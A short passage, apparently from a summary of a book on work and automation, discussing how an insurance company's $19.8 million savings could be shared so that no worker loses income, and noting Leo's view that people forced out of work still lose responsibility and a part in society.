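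The insurance company and its customers could make up the full $19.8 million and still be better off, so nobody would have to lose any income. Some of the staff would be happy to be paid without having to process claims. Leo would not consider the problem solved, because he believes people forced out of work also lose responsibility and a part in the life of their society (154).
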